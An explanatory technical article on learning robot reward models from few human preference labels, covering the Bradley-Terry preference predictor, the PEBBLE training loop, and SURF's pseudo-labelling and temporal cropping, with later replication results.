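# Training robot reward models from few preference labels with pseudo-labels and data augmentation

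## How a robot learns a reward from pairwise choices, and why labels run short

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a robot a task by asking people which of two short pieces of behaviour they prefer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward as a formula beforehand, and a policy, the network that picks the robot's actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples, and warn that a formula which only approximates the aim will often produce a policy that scores well but does the wrong thing. People can usually recognise the behaviour they want even when they can't define or demonstrate it, so the method learns the reward from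 their choices, which requires human attention.

### From choices to a reward

The unit of comparison is the segment, a short run of consecutive states and actions (typically 50 to 100 time steps) that a teacher watches as a clip. For a pair of segments σ⁰ and σ¹ the teacher gives a preference label *y*, which is 1 if σ¹ is better, 0 if σ⁰ is better and 0.5 if they are equally good. The labels train a reward model, a neural network that gives a score r̂ to each state and action. Nobody tells the network what any single step deserves. It has to find scores whose totals agree with the teacher's choices, and the link between totals and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

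$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

This probability is called the preference predictor. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Suppose two 50-step segments have total scores of 12 and 10. The predicted probability that the first is preferred is e¹²/(e¹² + e¹⁰) = 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Totals of 102 and 100 would give the same probability, because only the difference between the totals matters. A difference of 2 over 50 steps averages 0.04 per step, so small differences in per-step scores add up to a fairly confident prediction about the segments.

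Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled pairs:

$$L = -(1-y)\,\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) \;-\; y\,\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)$$

If the teacher preferred the segment with 12, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the teacher preferred the other segment, the loss is about 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is *P* − *y*, which is −0.12 for the first answer and 0.88 for the second, so training raises the gap slightly in the first case and lowers it much more strongly in the second. A wrong label on a pair the model already ranked correctly therefore changes the network far more than a correct label would.

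The formula adds up the scores of all steps with equal weight, and each step's score depends only on that step. These assumptions don't necessarily hold for people, who may judge a whole clip by one striking moment. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions. Its model takes earlier steps into account when scoring each step and learns how much weight to give each one. Most label-saving methods keep the plain sum.

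### The online loop

In online learning, the robot gathers new behaviour and new labels while it learns. Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel gave this loop its now standard form in *PEBBLE* (2021), and many later methods replace only one part of it.

1. The robot explores without any labels. The policy maximises the entropy of the states it visits, which drives it towards states it has seldom seen. An untrained policy produces incoherent motion, and a teacher who compares two incoherent clips can convey very little.
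2. The algorithm picks pairs of segments from the replay buffer, the store of the robot's past experience, and the teacher labels them.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels so far.
4. The updated model rescores every step in the replay buffer. Without this relabelling, the policy would learn from a mixture of old and new rewards, which can make training unstable.
5. The policy trains on the rescored buffer with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can reuse old experience. The new behaviour enters the buffer, and the loop returns to step 2.

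The most common variant of step 2 trains several reward models from different starting points and requests labels for the pairs on which they disagree. If a fraction *p* of the models scores one segment higher, the variance of their votes is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when they all agree and greatest when they split evenly. *PEBBLE* by default requested labels for the pairs on which the predictor was least certain, and tested disagreement as an alternative. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, ran PEBBLE with disagreement among three models. The evidence for choosing pairs by disagreement is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that it did worse than random selection on some tasks, whereas Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found it better than the other rules they tried.

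The teacher gives labels in small batches. In one setting that Park and colleagues used for a simulated manipulation task, the teacher answers 10 questions every 5,000 time steps, so the budget of 400 labels is spread over 40 sessions.

Researchers still build on PEBBLE and compare new methods against it. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added a rule that picks clips with plenty of motion in clearly different directions, and a bonus for exploring states that teachers seem to like. These additions raised average success on six simulated manipulation tasks from 53% to 86% after a million steps. Choosing better pairs for teachers to compare saves labels, and an engineer can combine this with pseudo-labels and data augmentation, which use the pairs that teachers are never asked about.

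### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline preference-based learning starts from recorded behaviour. The algorithm cuts segments out of the recordings, a teacher compares them, and the policy then trains without moving the robot, which avoids the cost and danger of trial and error. Shin and colleagues tested this on a simulated point mass, with a dataset that held only trips between random places in a maze. The system learned from a small number of comparisons to circle the maze counter-clockwise by combining pieces of different trips, although no recording showed a full circuit.

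The usual pipeline, which Kim and colleagues followed, trains the reward model on the labels, uses it to score every state and action in the dataset, and hands the scored dataset to an offline algorithm. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly here. It estimates the value of actions that the dataset never contains, and since no new experience arrives to correct an overestimate, the policy chases the errors. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never evaluating an unseen action. Their algorithm, IQL, fits three things:

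- a state value *V*(*s*), which leans towards the best recorded actions in that state. It minimises an asymmetric squared error, |τ − 1(*u* < 0)|·*u*² with *u* = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*). At τ = 0.9 an action that is better than *V* weighs nine times as much as one that is worse by the same amount;
- an action value *Q*(*s*,*a*), fitted to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, *r* + γ*V*(*s*′);
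- a policy that copies the recorded actions, each with weight exp(β(*Q* − *V*)), so that better actions count for more.

The learned reward enters only as *r* in the second item. If every reward is zero, *Q* and *V* settle at zero, all the weights equal 1, and the policy copies the dataset. The copy can score well without any labels where the recordings already show competent behaviour. Shin and colleagues found this on many standard offline datasets, and on several of them a reward of zero or a constant did as well as the true reward or better. A policy trained with all rewards at zero is the zero-reward control. Without that control for comparison, an offline score is little evidence of what the labels contributed.

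In earlier work, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the task, and the policy exploited what it missed. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. Their training method let the policy move away from the behaviour that people had judged. An algorithm like IQL keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which should limit this kind of failure, but it cannot correct a reward that is wrong for the recorded behaviour itself.

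### Test tasks and the scripted teacher

Studies of label-saving methods often use the same families of simulated tasks. The *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) is a set of continuous control problems, and these studies mostly use its locomotion tasks, which include a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged walker. In nearly every task in the suite, the true reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, according to *dm_control* (2020), the later description of the software. *Meta-World* (2019) offers 50 manipulation tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button or opening a window, and researchers usually report the percentage of successful attempts. Meta-World scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the benchmark went through many undocumented changes. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) traces those changes and provides a standardised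 version.

Offline work relies on *D4RL* (2020), a collection of recorded behaviour whose dataset names describe their quality. A "medium-expert" dataset, for instance, contains equal amounts of expert and weaker behaviour (*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2026), so half of it is already worth copying. The D4RL and Meta-World recordings are now both available in the public library described in *Minari* (2026).

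The teacher in most of these experiments is a program. A scripted teacher adds up the simulator's true reward over each segment and prefers the larger total:

$$y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t) > \sum_t r(s^0_t,a^0_t), \ \text{ otherwise } \ y = 0$$

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for labeling clips with a script instead of people. Testing many algorithms with people is too slow, and nobody has access to a person's true reward, so there would be nothing to measure the result against. With a script, researchers can compare the policy's true return with that of a policy trained on the true reward. But the script always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, whether the difference is 0.1 or 20, and it computes that total with the same equal-weight sum that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Lee and colleagues call evaluation on this ideal teacher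 alone unrealistic, and they built variants that make mistakes, skip questions or declare ties.

### Why labels run short

A set of *n* segments contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. With 1,000 segments that is 499,500 pairs, which require no extra work from the robot. Contractors in the study by Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per question on average. At that speed, one person would need between 416 and 694 hours to label every pair. Each segment appears in 999 pairs, so the pairs carry far less information than 499,500 independent ones would. Even so, a teacher who answers a few hundred questions leaves nearly all of the pairs unused.

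Earlier work gives an idea of how many answers the basic method needs.

| Work | Task | Labels | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | People |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari video games | 5,500 per game | People |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | The researchers |
| *PEBBLE* | Control Suite locomotion | 400 to 1,400 | Script |
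| *PEBBLE* | Meta-World manipulation | 2,500 to 50,000 | Script |
| *PEBBLE* | New behaviours without a known reward | 50 to 200 | People |
| Kim and colleagues | Offline datasets | 100 to 1,000 per dataset | The researchers |

Preference labels may not be expensive to collect. Christiano and colleagues thought the problem of labeling cost was nearly solved, since 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for the same experiment. Kim and colleagues needed at most ten minutes to label most of their datasets, and one to two hours for the rest.

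For the manipulation tasks, however, 50,000 answers at 3 to 5 seconds each take between 42 and 69 hours, and that covers only one skill on one arm. Minimum wage may also be the wrong rate to assume, since Kim and colleagues did their own labelling on the grounds that control tasks need people who know the domain and that crowd workers' answers can be noisy. As Park and colleagues point out, users who want different things from the same robot each need their own reward, so the labelling cost recurs with every new user.

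In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) wrote that many methods still require numerous human interactions. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that hundreds to thousands of comparisons are usually needed. Their experiments start with 10 labelled pairs and add 10,000 unlabelled pairs on D4RL and 50,000 on Meta-World.

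### Semi-supervised learning: the idea from image classification

Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The techniques that robot researchers borrowed were first developed for photographs. The simplest is pseudo-labelling, which Dong-Hyun Lee proposed for deep networks in 2013. A classifier predicts the class of an unlabelled image, then trains on the most probable class, called a pseudo-label, as if a person had supplied it. Usually, it trains on a pseudo-label only when the predicted probability exceeds a confidence threshold.

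The usual explanation for how a model can learn from its own output goes back to entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For two classes it is 0.69 (in natural units) at a probability of 0.5, about 0.37 at 0.88 and about 0.06 at 0.99. Reducing entropy on unlabelled examples moves the boundary between the classes away from regions where examples are dense, which helps if the classes form separate clusters. Training on pseudo-labels has much the same effect. It also makes the model more confident in its existing predictions, including the wrong ones, a tendency known as confirmation bias.

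A second technique, consistency regularization, trains the model to give the same answer for an image and an altered copy of it. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, joined the two. Their algorithm first alters an unlabelled image weakly, by flipping or shifting it, and takes the model's prediction *q*. If the largest probability in *q* is at least τ = 0.95, the top class becomes the pseudo-label q̂. The algorithm then distorts the same image heavily and trains the model to predict q̂ from the distorted version. For each unlabelled image *u* the loss is

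$$\ell_u = \mathbf{1}(\max q \ge \tau)\; H\bigl(\hat q,\; p(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u))\bigr)$$

where *H* is the cross-entropy and 𝒜 the heavy distortion. Early in training few predictions pass the threshold, so the real labels dominate; the pseudo-labels come in as the model grows more confident.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40, or four per class. FixMatch combines pseudo-labelling with consistency training, and each did far worse alone. With 250 labels, pseudo-labelling alone got 49.78% of the test images wrong and a basic form of consistency training 54.26%, against about 5% for FixMatch. The error of pseudo-labelling alone fell to 16.09% with 4,000 labels, so it did worse when labels were scarce, as they are for a robot with a few dozen answers. An earlier method, ReMixMatch, reached an error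 of 5.44% with 250 labels without pseudo-labels in Lee's sense, using heavy distortion and softer targets instead.

The preference predictor is a two-class classifier whose input is a pair of segments, and the replay buffer supplies plenty of unlabelled pairs. Park and colleagues could therefore apply pseudo-labelling and data augmentation from image classification to robots in SURF with few changes. Augmentation is harder to transfer, though, because a list of joint angles has no alteration as obviously harmless as flipping a photograph of a cat. Errors also do more damage than the single wrong answer an image classifier would give, because a policy that maximises a learned reward will steer the robot towards states that the reward overrates.

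## Pseudo-labels from the reward model's own confident predictions

SURF changes only the step of PEBBLE's loop in which the reward model trains on the labels collected so far. After each session with the teacher, the algorithm also draws random pairs of segments from the replay buffer and keeps them unlabelled. Park and colleagues drew 10 unlabelled pairs for each labelled one when the total budget was 1,000 labels or more, and 100 when it was smaller. The buffer can supply far more, and they limited the number only to save computing time.

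### One training step

Each update of the reward model goes as follows.

1. The algorithm draws a batch of *B* labelled pairs and a batch of μ*B* unlabelled ones.
2. For each unlabelled pair, the current reward model gives the probability that one segment beats the other. The likelier winner becomes the pseudo-label ŷ, which is always 0 or 1 and never a tie.
3. The algorithm drops every unlabelled pair whose likelier winner has a probability of τ or less.
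4. It cuts a shorter run of steps out of each remaining segment, labelled or not, and keeps the pair's label. This is temporal cropping.
5. The network's weights move so as to reduce the joint loss.

The joint loss, averaged over the two batches, is

$$L = \ell(\tilde\sigma_l^0, \tilde\sigma_l^1, y) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\bigl(\max(P_u,\, 1-P_u) > \tau\bigr)\;\ell(\tilde\sigma_u^0, \tilde\sigma_u^1, \hat y)$$

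Here ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss, the subscripts *l* and *u* stand for labelled and unlabelled pairs, and a tilde marks a cropped segment. *P*ᵤ is the preference predictor's output for the uncropped pair.

When the inputs were lists of joint angles and positions, Park and colleagues set the loss weight λ to 1 and the batch ratio μ to 4 on every task. The confidence threshold τ was 0.999 for Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah-run, and 0.99 for the rest. They made the unlabelled batch larger than the labelled one because many of its pairs fall below the threshold.

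The algorithm recomputes the pseudo-labels at every update, so a wrong one can disappear once new answers from the teacher have corrected the model. The teacher labels the pairs on which the ensemble's three networks disagree most, while the reward model labels those for which it already predicts a preference confidently.

### What the threshold demands

If Δ is the difference between the two summed scores, the preference predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). A pair passes the threshold τ when |Δ| exceeds ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

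| Threshold τ | Gap needed in summed reward | Per step, over 50 steps | Largest slope of the loss on an accepted, unaltered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

These gaps are small compared with the largest the network can produce. Park and colleagues bound each step's score between −1 and 1, so the totals of two 50-step segments can differ by as much as 100. A gap of 4.6 is under 5% of that. A small error repeated at every step could be enough to push a pair past the threshold with the wrong label.

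FixMatch used a confidence threshold of 0.95 for photographs, and Park and colleagues suggest that a preference predictor needs a higher one because it has only two classes. The arithmetic supports them, since an undecided classifier gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5 but each of ten classes only 0.1. With ten classes, one class reaches 0.95 when its score exceeds each of the others by ln 171, or 5.1, assuming the other nine share the remaining probability equally. With two classes, a gap of 2.9 is enough. A two-class threshold would have to be 0.994 to require the same gap of 5.1, and that value falls between SURF's two settings.

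The number of classes doesn't by itself determine how high the threshold must be, though. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a threshold of only 0.8 for reward models that choose between two written answers. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on 43,750 labelled comparisons, a sixteenth of their data, and used it to label the rest over three rounds. Its average accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose from 68.8% to 84.2%, against 86.2% for a model trained on all the true labels. A model that starts from tens of thousands of labels probably makes fewer mistakes at confidences just above 0.8 than a robot's reward model that starts from ten. He and colleagues still needed some threshold because, as they point out, training on every pseudo-label would produce a model no better than the one that made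 the labels.

A probability of 0.99 from the preference predictor also doesn't mean that 99% of such pseudo-labels are right. Suppose a reward model's scores for two segments differ by 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Tripling every score would leave the ranking of all segments unchanged, but it would raise the gap to 6 and the probability to 0.998, enough to pass a threshold of 0.99. Training does enlarge the scores. Bai, Zhao and colleagues observe in *STAR* (2025) that the cross-entropy loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so it pushes the model towards ever larger gaps on the few labelled pairs. Training on pseudo-labels widens the gaps further, which lets more pairs pass the threshold. When He and colleagues trained a smaller language model, pseudo-labels made up 43.5% of the training data in the first round and about 57% in the next two.

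Bai and colleagues treat this growing confidence as a fault. They replace each label of 1 with 1 − ε and each 0 with ε, so the loss is lowest when the gap between the two totals is ln((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.01, that gap is 4.6. SURF, which is also meant for training with few labels, starts to accept pseudo-labels at the same gap when its threshold is 0.99, and then pushes the totals further apart. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, removing the softened labels from the full method lowered success on Window Open from 65% to 50%, and tasks with few labels did best with a larger ε.

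### Where the learning signal comes from

The last column of the table is puzzling. The pseudo-label on an accepted pair agrees with the model's prediction, so if the input stays the same, the slope *P* − *y* is smaller in size than 1 − τ. A labelled pair on which the model is undecided has a slope of 0.5, at least 50 times as large at a threshold of 0.99 and 500 times at 0.999. Even if all four unlabelled pairs for each labelled one are accepted and their slopes add up, the total is below 0.04.

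The pseudo-label also matches the preference the model already predicts. Training on it widens the gap between the two segments' predicted rewards and can't reverse their order. It can only change the ranking of other segments, because the same network weights score every segment.

These limits matter most before the model has fitted the labelled pairs. A network with three layers of 256 units can soon fit a hundred of them, and their gradients then shrink as well. Park and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients don't necessarily mean small updates.

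Cropping gets around the limit because the model assigns the pseudo-label on the full pair but trains on the shortened one, where it may be less confident. For a full pair with a gap of 5, the predicted probability is 0.993 and the slope is about 0.007. If the cropped pair has a gap of only 2, the slope is 0.12, nearly 18 times as large. If cropping reverses the order and leaves a gap of −1, the slope is 0.73, which is larger than for a labelled pair on which the model is undecided. So when each network trains on its own pseudo-labels, most of the learning signal must come from altered copies on which it is less confident than on the originals.

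A peer reviewer of SURF apparently raised the same difficulty. According to *PbRL*, a blogger's Chinese-language notes on the paper and its reviews, the reviewer asked why high-confidence pairs should improve the result so much when their loss is already very small. The blogger summarizes the reply as saying that high thresholds are well established in semi-supervised learning. FixMatch does use a high threshold, but it also distorts each image heavily before training on it.

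An ensemble could supply a second source of signal, depending on how the networks share labels. Park and colleagues train three reward models but write the loss for a single predictor, and the paper doesn't specify whether each network labels pairs for itself or all three use a shared label. Suppose the networks' reward gaps on an unaltered pair are 9, 6 and 0. The average gap is 5, so a label based on the averaged reward would pass the 0.99 confidence threshold. The loss would then have a slope of 0.5 for the third network, which predicts even odds. If each network labeled pairs for itself, the third would discard this pair and learn nothing from it. Shared labels would therefore provide more signal, but they would also make the networks more alike, and SURF relies on disagreement among them to choose the teacher's questions.

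### Results with an error-free teacher

Park and colleagues built SURF on PEBBLE and compared the two using the same number of labels from a scripted teacher that makes no mistakes. They averaged each result over five runs. They also trained SAC, the policy-learning algorithm that both methods use, on the true reward as an upper reference.

The SURF paper reports that the method improved on PEBBLE in each of six Meta-World manipulation tasks and matched SAC in four. The clearest case is Window Open, where SURF reached the level of SAC with 400 labels while PEBBLE stayed far behind. PEBBLE had needed 2,500 labels for a comparable result in its original experiments. At the 3 to 5 seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, a person would need 20 to 33 minutes to give 400 labels.

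Window Open, however, was one of the tasks with smaller label budgets. The budgets for the manipulation tasks were 400, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 labels, and both Hammer and Sweep Into had 10,000. Answering that many queries would take 8 to 14 hours. SURF's gain on Sweep Into looks doubtful, because *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts SURF's reported success rate at about 75%, close to PEBBLE's.

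The three locomotion tasks were Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk, with budgets of 100 or 1,000 labels. Park and colleagues describe both budgets as a few minutes of human time, although 1,000 answers would take closer to an hour. They report that SURF significantly improved on PEBBLE in all three tasks. PEBBLE had matched SAC on these tasks with 1,400 labels in its original experiments, but Park and colleagues claim only that SURF beats PEBBLE at the smaller budgets.

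Park and colleagues also tested SURF on the three locomotion tasks with camera images of 84 by 84 pixels instead of joint angles and positions. They trained the policy with DrQ-v2, an algorithm designed for images. SURF improved on PEBBLE, and with only 200 labels on Walker-walk it came close to a policy trained on the true reward. They had to change the settings for these runs, reducing the batch ratio from 4 to 1 on every task. On Cheetah-run they also lowered the threshold from 0.999 to 0.99. On the other two tasks they cut the loss weight from 1 to 0.1, so the pseudo-labels there had much less influence than in the main experiments.

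### How much the pseudo-labels contribute

Park and colleagues added pseudo-labels and cropping to PEBBLE one at a time to separate the effects of SURF's two parts. On Walker-walk with 100 labels, pseudo-labels alone clearly sped up learning and raised the final return. Cropping helped with or without pseudo-labels, and the combination did best. The pattern was the same on Window Open with 400 labels and Hammer with 10,000.

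So pseudo-labels helped even where no cropped copy could supply the missing signal. This might be because all three networks shared the same pseudo-labels. Many small gradients, rescaled by Adam, might also add up to enough to explain it.

Some of SURF's gain over PEBBLE could also come from training the reward model longer. In the commands that Park and colleagues published with their code, the setting `reward_update` controls how long the reward model trains after each session. It is 1,000 for SURF and 50 for PEBBLE on Walker-walk, and 20 and 10 on Hammer. More data justifies more training, but a fair test of the pseudo-labels would give PEBBLE the longer training as well.

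The sensitivity tests all used Walker-walk with 100 labels:

- **Threshold.** Values of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results, and 0.95 did worse. This fits the arithmetic above, since 0.95 lets in pairs whose average scores differ by only 0.06 per step.
- **Batch ratio.** Ratios of 1, 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Performance fell slightly at 7, which Park and colleagues put down to overfitting to the unlabelled pairs.
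- **Loss weight.** Among 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, the choice mattered more than for either of the other settings. Park and colleagues kept the value at 1 for simplicity and expected that tuning it would bring further gains.

Results on one task are weak evidence that a method is robust, especially since the main experiments used different thresholds for different tasks and the image experiments changed two of the three settings on every task. Someone teaching a robot a new skill also has no true reward for comparing the settings, so they would have to choose the values in advance or use some of their labels to test them.

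### What later experiments found

SURF became a standard baseline, so several research groups have rerun it alongside PEBBLE with error-free scripted teachers. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. They kept both methods' original settings and ran each condition ten times. To score a method, they divided its policy's true return by that of SAC trained on the true reward, then averaged the ratio over all of training, so a method that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same level late.

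| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

SURF scored higher than PEBBLE in nine of the ten conditions, with an overall mean of 0.55 against 0.46. The differences on Button Press are negligible given the standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.29 across runs, but the gain on Walker-walk with 50 labels is much larger than the spread. The exception was Cheetah-run, where ten times as many labels raised PEBBLE from 0.35 to 0.86 while SURF stayed at 0.56. This could happen if the reward model learned a wrong ranking early and then reinforced it with its own labels, but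 Metcalf and colleagues didn't test for that.

Bai and colleagues found the opposite overall. They ran both methods five times on the same three locomotion tasks and on Button Press, Window Open and Sweep Into, with budgets between 100 and 4,000 labels. As a fraction of SAC's score, SURF averaged 0.55 on locomotion and 0.31 on manipulation, while PEBBLE averaged 0.70 and 0.36. On Cheetah-run, the policy's value estimates under SURF were 32% too high, compared with 7% for Bai and colleagues' own method, which restrains the policy as well as the reward model. The reward, the policy's learning algorithm or both can cause such an overestimate, so this result doesn't show that pseudo-labels caused it.

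The most recent comparison had mixed results. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) tested the two methods five times on each of six locomotion tasks, in which a perfect policy scores about 1,000. SURF had the higher mean return on four tasks, including Walker-walk (367 against 246) and Walker-stand (293 against 154). It did worse on Quadruped-run (120 against 215), and both methods failed almost completely on Humanoid-stand. The standard deviations on Walker-walk exceed 200, so the difference of 121 between the two five-run averages could easily be chance.

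Kharyal and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of whole trajectories matched the true reward's, on a scale from −1 to 1. SURF scored higher than PEBBLE on Walker-walk (0.54 against 0.47), but lower on Cheetah-run (0.84 against 0.88) and Humanoid-stand (0.16 against 0.35). These scores are more direct evidence about pseudo-labels than returns are, because they don't depend on how well the policy exploits the reward. They show no general improvement in the learned reward.

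The reruns differ in their budgets, in how they score a policy and in their settings, and no single difference accounts for the disagreement. Bai and colleagues tested Window Open with 100 labels, a quarter of the number Park and colleagues used. They also gave all methods the same settings, and if those included the length of reward training, SURF may have had fewer updates than its published commands specify. Some baselines called SURF aren't the full method. *ICPL* (2024), which uses a language model to write reward functions, kept the pseudo-labels but left out the cropping, which supplies most of the signal if each network labels for itself.

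The reruns make it plausible that SURF improves on PEBBLE when labels are very scarce, but none reproduces the consistent improvement that Park and colleagues reported. These teachers also made no errors. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that SURF was often the worst of four methods when the teacher makes mistakes, possibly because the reward model copies those mistakes into its pseudo-labels.

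## Temporal cropping, consistency losses and the similarity trap

Park and colleagues used temporal cropping to make altered copies of clips that a teacher should still rank the same way. Cropping turns each labeled pair into many slightly different training examples. It also acts as consistency regularization, because the reward model has to rank the two clips the same way whichever part of them it sees. Both benefits depend on the original label still being right for the shortened clips.

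### How SURF crops a pair

The algorithm starts from two 60-step segments and their label, which comes from the teacher or from the reward model.

1. It draws one length at random between 45 and 55 steps and uses it for both segments.
2. It draws a separate starting point for each segment, such that a run of that length fits inside the 60 steps.
3. It cuts out the two runs and gives them the label of the full pair.

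SURF repeats this at every update of the reward model. At a length of 50, each segment has 11 possible starting points, so a pair has 121 combinations. Over all the lengths, a pair has 1,441 different crops. These are far from independent, since any two crops of the same segment share at least 30 steps.

The two crops need equal lengths because the preference predictor compares summed rewards, as Park and colleagues point out. Suppose both clips show the same behaviour and the model scores every step at 0.5. Crops of 55 and 45 steps would total 27.5 and 22.5, a gap of 5. The longer crop would get a 0.993 probability of being preferred, above SURF's usual threshold of 0.99, only because it is longer. The starting points can differ, since a sum doesn't depend on when each step happened.

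### When the label survives

Park and colleagues assume that a teacher may keep the same preference when both clips are slightly shifted or shortened. This is plausible for steady behaviour such as walking, where one run of 50 steps looks much like the next, but less so when a brief event determines the preference.

A 60-step segment has 11 possible 50-step crops. An event on the first step appears in only 1 of them, an event on the sixth step appears in 6, and an event anywhere from the 11th step to the 50th appears in all 11. Averaging over all the crop lengths that SURF uses gives similar figures, about 10% for the first step and 60% for the sixth.

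Suppose a two-legged robot walks briskly for 57 steps in one clip and falls over in the last three, while in the other clip it shuffles slowly without falling. A person may well prefer the shuffle because of the fall. But 8 of the 11 crops of the brisk clip end before the fall. Those crops pair good walking with shuffling under a label that favours shuffling, so training on them lowers the scores of the better gait.

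A grasp near the edge of a clip causes a similar error. Suppose an arm reaches for a block and closes on it at step 58, while in the other clip the arm hovers just above the block throughout. The teacher prefers the grasp, but most crops leave it out and keep the label, even though a teacher who saw only the crops might choose the hovering arm. The error could help, since it gives credit to the reaching that led to the grasp. The fall may also have begun in the strides just before it. Cropping spreads credit and blame over neighbouring steps, which helps when those steps caused the event but otherwise does harm.

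A scripted teacher would label the walking example differently. Suppose striding earns 0.8 per step, shuffling 0.5 and lying on the ground 0. The totals are 45.6 and 30, so the script picks the clip that ends in a fall. Every 50-step crop supports that choice, with at least 37.6 against 25. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, removing 10 steps from each segment changes the difference between their totals by at most 10, so cropping can't flip a label when the totals differ by more than that. Labels on closer pairs can flip, but the average rewards of those clips differ by at most about 0.17 per step. Experiments with such a script therefore don't test the cases where cropping should do the most damage.

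Some methods edit a video's timing to change its label. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) describes recent reward models that learn from artificial failures, which researchers make by reversing successful robot videos, stopping them early or making them stall. Under these methods, a successful grasp with its end cut off becomes a failure, whereas SURF would keep the favourable label. These methods edit recordings of complete attempts, while SURF trims at most a quarter of a segment, which can come from anywhere in an episode. The two approaches conflict only when the trimmed steps contain the moment that completes the task.

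### Experiments with cropping and other alterations

In the component tests on Walker-walk, Window Open and Hammer, cropping improved PEBBLE even without pseudo-labels. Park and colleagues then tested four strengths of cropping on Walker-walk with 100 labels. They set the cropping range, which is half the difference between the longest and shortest crop, to 2, 5, 10 and 20. All four beat PEBBLE without cropping, though 20 did slightly worse than 10.

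A range of 20 is a severe crop. In the settings that Park and colleagues list, the segment before cropping is always 50 steps plus twice the range. If they kept to that rule, a range of 20 means keeping only 30 to 70 of 90 steps. Cropping still helped, which suggests that a walking robot earns its reward quite evenly over time. The longer segments may also have helped on their own, since each label would then be based on 90-step segments instead of 50-step ones.

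The camera-image experiments used gentler crops on two of the three tasks. Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk used crops of 48 to 52 steps from 54-step segments, while Cheetah-run kept the usual 45 to 55 steps from 60-step segments.

Park and colleagues also compared cropping with two ways of altering the states themselves, again on Walker-walk with 100 labels:

- **Random amplitude scaling** multiplies every state in a clip by the same random number between 0.8 and 1.2. It improved PEBBLE, but less than cropping did.
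- **Gaussian noise** adds random values with a standard deviation of 1 to the state, with the same values at every step. It made PEBBLE worse.

Combining cropping with either noise or scaling brought no further improvement. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is very strong for this kind of input. On an angle in radians, that is 57 degrees, enough to make an upright robot look like a fallen one. Scaling by 1.2 turns a speed of 1 metre per second into 1.2, which may deserve a different reward. Cropping avoids these problems because the robot went through every step in a crop.

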